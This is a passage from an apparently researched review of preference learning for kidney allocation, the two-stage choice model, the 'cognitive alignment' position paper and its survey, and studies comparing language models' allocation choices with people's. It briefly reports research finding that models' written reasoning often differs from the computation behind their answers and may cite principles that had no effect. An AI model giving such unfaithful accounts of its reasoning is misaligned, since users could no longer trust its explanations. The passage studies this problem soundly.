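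These arguments explain some of the results in *Moral Change or Noise?* better than others. Lasting conflict could explain why some people kept changing their answers while their models stayed much the same, but it doesn't easily explain why others came to rely on fewer features. Concerns about the whole pattern mainly help explain why a formula fits someone's choices badly, and less directly why that person answers the same question differently on different days. Flanigan and Si did not test their account on repeated answers, so conflict is only a possible cause of the instability. If it is the cause, neither the earlier nor the later answer is the person's settled preference, and an AI that adopts either will treat a hard dilemma as resolved.

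The harm done by forced answers depends on how it is measured. Flanigan and Si simulated people who settled their indecision by tossing a coin, following their top priority or favoring whoever was most like themselves. The rules a program learned from their answers lost at most 2.6% of the available benefit on average, but in the worst single decisions they lost between 17% and 39%.

Flanigan and Si propose letting people report that they cannot decide. In simulations with a moderate amount of indecision, an active-learning program that used these reports came close to the true weights after about 25 questions. Its total error was below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 2, while a program limited to forced choices had an error of 0.16 after 100 questions. Participants in earlier kidney experiments often reported indecision when they had the option. But the simulated people reported their indecision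 accurately, apart from some random noise, and Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might overuse the option to avoid the effort of deciding.

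## Modeling human reasoning and the case for AI that shares it

A model can predict most of a person's choices and still misrepresent their reasons. A weighted sum, for example, can't express the thresholds that some people described in the kidney interviews. Cousins and colleagues built a model that can learn such rules from a person's choices, and presented the work at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026.

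### Editing rules

In the model's first stage, an editing rule simplifies or transforms each feature of a patient. A person might ignore a feature, reduce it to a yes-or-no question, or give each extra year less weight than the one before. In the second stage, a fixed rule, such as the Bradley-Terry formula, combines the edited features and compares the two patients.

Suppose Patient A has three dependents and would gain 10 years of life from a transplant, while Patient B has one dependent and would gain 20. If a person gives 1 point to each dependent and 0.1 to each year (invented weights), A scores 3 + 1 = 4 and B scores 1 + 2 = 3. If the person instead gives 1 point for having any dependents, A scores 1 + 1 = 2 and B scores 1 + 2 = 3. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the patient with the higher score has a 73% chance of being chosen in both cases, so changing the editing rule for dependents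 reverses the prediction.

The rule for one feature can also depend on another. If the person counts years gained only for patients without dependents, A and B both score 1, and each has a 50% chance.

### What the axioms require

Cousins and colleagues derive this model from five axioms, or basic assumptions about how a person's choices behave:

- The order of presentation doesn't matter. If A has a 73% chance against B, then B has a 27% chance against A.
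- The chance of choosing A over C follows from the chances of choosing A over B and B over C.
- For any patient and any probability between 0 and 1, there is another possible patient who would produce that probability. This is a technical condition.
- The effect of changing two features follows from the effects of changing each one alone.
- A looser version of the previous axiom lets certain features, such as dependents, affect how the others count.

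The team proves that anyone who satisfies the first three axioms chooses as if comparing two scores:

P(A chosen) = σ(S(A) − S(B))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. With that formula, if A has a 73% chance against B and B has a 73% chance against C, A leads C by 1 + 1 = 2 points and has an 88% chance. Adding the axiom about separate features makes each score a sum, with one editing rule per feature:

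S(x) = h_1(x_1) + h_2(x_2) + … + h_d(x_d)

In the looser version, each rule h_i can vary with the chosen context features. The ordinary weighted sum is the special case in which every editing rule multiplies by a constant.

Each axiom looks mild, but together they exclude some shortcuts people use. For example, someone might give 1 point to whichever patient would gain more years. A patient who would gain 30 years then leads one who would gain 20 by 1 point, and the second leads a third who would gain 10 by 1 point. If these leads were differences between the patients' scores, the first patient would lead the third by 2 points, but under this rule the lead is still 1. The model can only approximate such a rule. Cousins and colleagues regard the axioms as describing the process a person would ideally follow, and acknowledge that people sometimes violate them. The model may therefore be more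 consistent than the person it represents.

### Tests on kidney choices

The team tested the model on 55 participants from Keswani's earlier studies with Boerstler, 15 from the smaller study and 40 from the larger. They also created five simulated people who followed rules reported in the interviews, and generated 1,000 choices for each. They trained a separate model for each person on 70% of that person's choices and used it to predict the rest. The table shows average accuracy for the two-stage model and some of the alternatives.

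| Model | Smaller study | Larger study | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Generalized additive model | 87% | 84% | 88% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

On real choices, the two-stage model was at most one percentage point more accurate than logistic regression. Its lead was larger on the simulated people, but they used the kinds of rules it was designed to learn. These results show that the added structure doesn't reduce accuracy on this task. They are weak evidence that the model's process matches human reasoning, because logistic regression predicts real choices almost as well using a different process.

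The stronger argument for the model is that people can inspect its rules. For P4, a participant in the smaller study, the rules gave the most weight to dependents and drinking and very little to past crimes. The first dependent counted for much more than the second, and years gained counted only for patients with no dependents. Logistic regression identified which features mattered but missed both of these patterns. The two-stage model was also slightly more accurate for P4, at 78% versus 76%. Its description of P4's reasoning is plausible, but the paper doesn't report whether P4 recognized it, and the team says the model's interpretability still needs testing with users.

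The researchers know the true rule behind a simulated person's choices. One simulated person gave a point to any patient with dependents, a point to any patient who had waited more than six years, and a point to whichever patient would gain more years. The learned curves for dependents and waiting time rose in about the right places. Accuracy was only 76%, partly because the researchers had added random noise to the choices.

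### The case for cognitive alignment

In *We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning*, a position paper published at the machine learning conference ICML, Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) explain why such models might be worth building. They argue for cognitive alignment, meaning that an AI should reason much as its user would with enough time and information, and should report that reasoning truthfully. They believe many people would prefer such an AI for high-stakes decisions, and that the field should be able to provide it.

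They claim that some people, organizations and governments may refuse to let an AI act for them unless it is cognitively aligned. They don't claim that cognitive alignment is always best, even when the stakes are high. They want it to complement existing alignment methods, and they agree that accuracy is one of the most important criteria.

The paper makes two criticisms of current methods. The first is that users often can't verify an AI's explanations. The paper cites Barez and colleagues, who found that the reasoning a language model writes out often differs from the computation behind its answer. Constitutional AI, which trains a model to criticize and revise its answers using written principles, has a similar weakness, because the model may cite a principle that had no effect on its answer.

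The other complaint is that an AI's reasoning may be unfamiliar to users even when they can see it. A weighted sum is easy to inspect, but a person who thinks in thresholds may not recognize it as their own reasoning.

Recent evidence gives this second complaint some support. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested how well language models predict the responses of 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. The training that turns a model into a useful assistant made its predictions worse. The effect was small but grew across generations of Qwen models, from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Telling a model about a participant's age, education and other characteristics barely helped it predict that person's responses.

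The loss isn't inevitable, since Binz and colleagues also found that Centaur, a model trained on data from such experiments, predicted people better on new tasks. Zhu et al. (2026), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, trained language models to write out reasoning that predicts people's risky choices. This could offer explanations in ordinary language instead of the two-stage model's curves, but users would still need a way to verify those explanations.

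### What people said they wanted

Keswani and colleagues also surveyed 150 people in the United States, excluding eight who finished unusually quickly or slowly. Participants read about three imaginary AIs. The first cannot accurately explain its output. The second explains itself accurately, but its reasoning can feel "foreign to human ways of thinking". The third also explains itself accurately and mirrors how "a thoughtful, informed person" would approach the problem.

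If all three were equally accurate, 86.6% of participants could imagine a scenario in which they would prefer the human-reasoning AI. This is a weak test of preference, because one scenario is enough. A statistically significant majority chose human reasoning for five of the survey's 16 specific uses, including moral dilemmas, medical allocation, bail and military targeting. Participants leaned toward machine reasoning for software problems, investment risk and credit card fraud.

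Holding accuracy equal isolates people's preferences about reasoning, but the survey doesn't show how much accuracy they would give up for familiar reasoning, a choice real users may face. It is also unclear what an accurate answer to a moral dilemma would be.

The wording also favored human reasoning. The survey described it as "thoughtful" and "informed" but described the machine's reasoning as "foreign," when it could have said thorough and able to notice what people miss. Many participants also gave reasons that apply equally to both AIs that explain themselves. One wrote, "I would prefer to know the process it used to come to the conclusion."

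The description also did not say that the AI would reason like the participant, so the five majorities are better evidence that people want AI to reason like a human than that they want AI to reason as they do. In the bail question, the AI was deciding "your eligibility", so the participant was the person affected by the decision, not the AI's user.

Later questions, about autonomous vehicles and kidney allocation, tested the paper's thesis more directly. They described the human-reasoning AI as deciding the way the participant would want to with enough time and information. Participants generally ranked an easily understood AI of this kind above an easily understood machine-reasoning AI, even when they could modify only the machine-reasoning one. This is the survey's best evidence that people value similarity itself. But the survey also described the machine-reasoning AI as using a different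 process from the one participants would want to use, which made it easy to reject.

Participants also rated, from 0 to 5, how much each of five qualities would increase their trust in an AI. The rating for deciding as the participant would was 0.37 points higher in high-stakes situations than in low-stakes ones, the smallest increase of the five. The increase was 0.80 for clear explanations and 0.76 for correcting the user's errors or biases, which an AI that copied the user's reasoning exactly would not do.

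### Building an AI that reasons like its user

Keswani and colleagues don't propose that AI copy human reasoning exactly. In one of their examples, a physician might want an AI that allocates kidneys the way the physician would when calm and rested. To build it, researchers need to learn which parts of the physician's reasoning to keep.

The paper suggests asking people to explain their choices, then comparing the explanations with other evidence. Eye tracking can show which facts a person looks at. Follow-up questions can vary only the features the person called important, to test whether their choices change as the explanation implies. Researchers could also show people the learned model and let them correct it. With the two-stage model, for example, someone who sees a curve that rises with every dependent might flatten it after the first.

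What people say will sometimes conflict with what they choose. The authors imagine a hiring manager who says they value educational diversity but keeps choosing graduates of elite universities. An AI could point this out and ask whether to change the model or the decisions. This might help the manager notice an unwanted bias, although the authors say there is little evidence about how best to handle such conflicts.

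Researchers also need to know how similar an AI must be to its user, and which differences the user would not tolerate. The paper cites work by Borders and colleagues, who found that military medics were willing to delegate to colleagues with somewhat different attitudes to personal risk. But medics who ignored group membership when choosing whom to treat often refused to delegate to someone who favored their own group.

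### Objections and replies

Keswani and colleagues argue that resembling the human brain doesn't give a neural network human concepts or reasoning. They are replying to people who think this resemblance makes further cognitive alignment unnecessary. To those who think good performance is enough, they reply that it often is, but that some users will still want familiar reasoning for important decisions.

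Another objection is that cognitive alignment would make AI less accurate. The authors see no reason in principle why it must, and they cite the two-stage model as an early example. That model has succeeded only on choices between patients described by four or five features, so this is weak evidence about tasks such as medical diagnosis.

Critics may also doubt that one person can supply enough data to train a model. The authors suggest starting with narrow tasks and using people's explanations to reduce the number of choices needed. They concede that people can't always explain their reasoning accurately and may misrepresent it, but they cite research suggesting that self-reports are more accurate than many other ways of learning what people think.

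The paper has only one sentence on the possibility that an AI with unfamiliar reasoning might catch its user's mistakes. Suppose a doctor and an AI each misdiagnose 20 of the same 100 patients. If they make the same 20 mistakes, the AI's opinion doesn't help the doctor. If they are wrong about different patients, at least one of them is right about every patient, although the doctor still has to work out which.

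Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) develop this idea mathematically in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* They argue that if the person's and the AI's errors are too strongly correlated, no rule for combining their answers and confidence can beat the better of the two. Their analysis applies to questions with a correct answer, not to discussions in which a person and an AI work out a new answer together.

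There is evidence from medicine that differences can help. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, physicians and language models made different kinds of errors. When a model failed to list the correct diagnosis, an individual physician listed it 30-38% of the time, depending on the model.

But people don't always benefit from a capable AI. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to a language model and 74% for those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access. The physicians might have used the model's advice better if its reasoning had been more familiar to them, but the trial didn't test that.

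Familiarity can also produce trust that an AI hasn't earned. *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* reports a link between people's reactions to an AI's moral verdicts and whether those verdicts match their existing beliefs. The paper notes that this isn't always irrational, but an AI that agrees with its user may be repeating the user's mistake.

The argument for cognitive alignment is strongest when an AI acts on someone's behalf and must follow that person's standards. It is weaker when someone wants a second opinion on a factual question, because an AI that reasons differently may be more useful.

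### How language models allocate kidneys

Current language models don't reliably follow people's standards in kidney allocation, where doing so matters. *Who Gets the Kidney?* compared people's choices with those of models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The models usually agreed with most people when one patient was clearly the stronger candidate. When some features supported one patient and some the other, most models often favored the patient most people would not have chosen.

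People generally gave age more importance than drinking, while many models did the reverse. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whatever the patients' health or drinking habits. People sometimes chose an older patient over a young heavy drinker with a history of cancer. In other comparisons, the models gave more weight than people did to years gained and working hours, and less to waiting time.

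The models were also too decisive. In one set of comparisons, 17% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of the models' answers. When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, the models rarely used it.

Training one small model, Qwen-3-14B, on 3,960 of people's decisions raised its accuracy in predicting their choices from 58% to 77%. An ordinary decision tree reached 78%. The trained models also began to choose the coin flip, but mostly when the person had made a definite choice. They missed more than three-quarters of the cases in which people were undecided.

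These results support Keswani and colleagues' concern that agreement on easy cases can hide different priorities. They don't show that the models were wrong whenever they disagreed with the public, since a clinician might also give more weight to years gained than most laypeople do. Newer models may decide differently.

### Whose reasoning to follow

If the public, doctors and patients disagree, someone has to decide whose reasoning the AI should share. Keswani (2024) raised a similar question in a talk at IIT Delhi, *How Do We Involve People in AI Decision-Making?* The abstract says that technical work on reducing harm often leaves open "whose norms are followed" and can fail when designers' assumptions differ from the values of the people affected.

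Keswani proposed democratizing AI development by asking users, experts and other stakeholders what harms they see and what outcomes they expect. Using image search, elections and medical decisions as examples, he argued that participation has to suit the setting and depends on good methods for learning what people want. The position paper focuses more narrowly on an AI's users, who may not be the people affected by its decisions. For example, an AI that reproduced a hospital administrator's reasoning could still fail to reflect the values of the hospital's patients.

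Keswani's 2026 *Responsible AI* course at IIT Delhi also covers participation, along with fairness, explanation and alignment. Students read about algorithmic fairness in India and the limits of common fairness measures. The required alignment readings include *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* and the original paper on Constitutional AI, a method the position paper criticizes. An article by Yoshua Bengio and others on extreme AI risks is optional, as is a piece by Eliezer Yudkowsky on why alignment is hard.

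Keswani can assign a reading because he thinks students should know about it, without agreeing with it. The syllabus, the talk abstract, the position paper and his homepage don't directly state his views on catastrophic AI risk, a pause in AI development or particular regulations. The position paper does say that cognitive alignment may be necessary for trustworthy AI in areas such as medical triage and military decisions, but isn't enough to justify using AI there.
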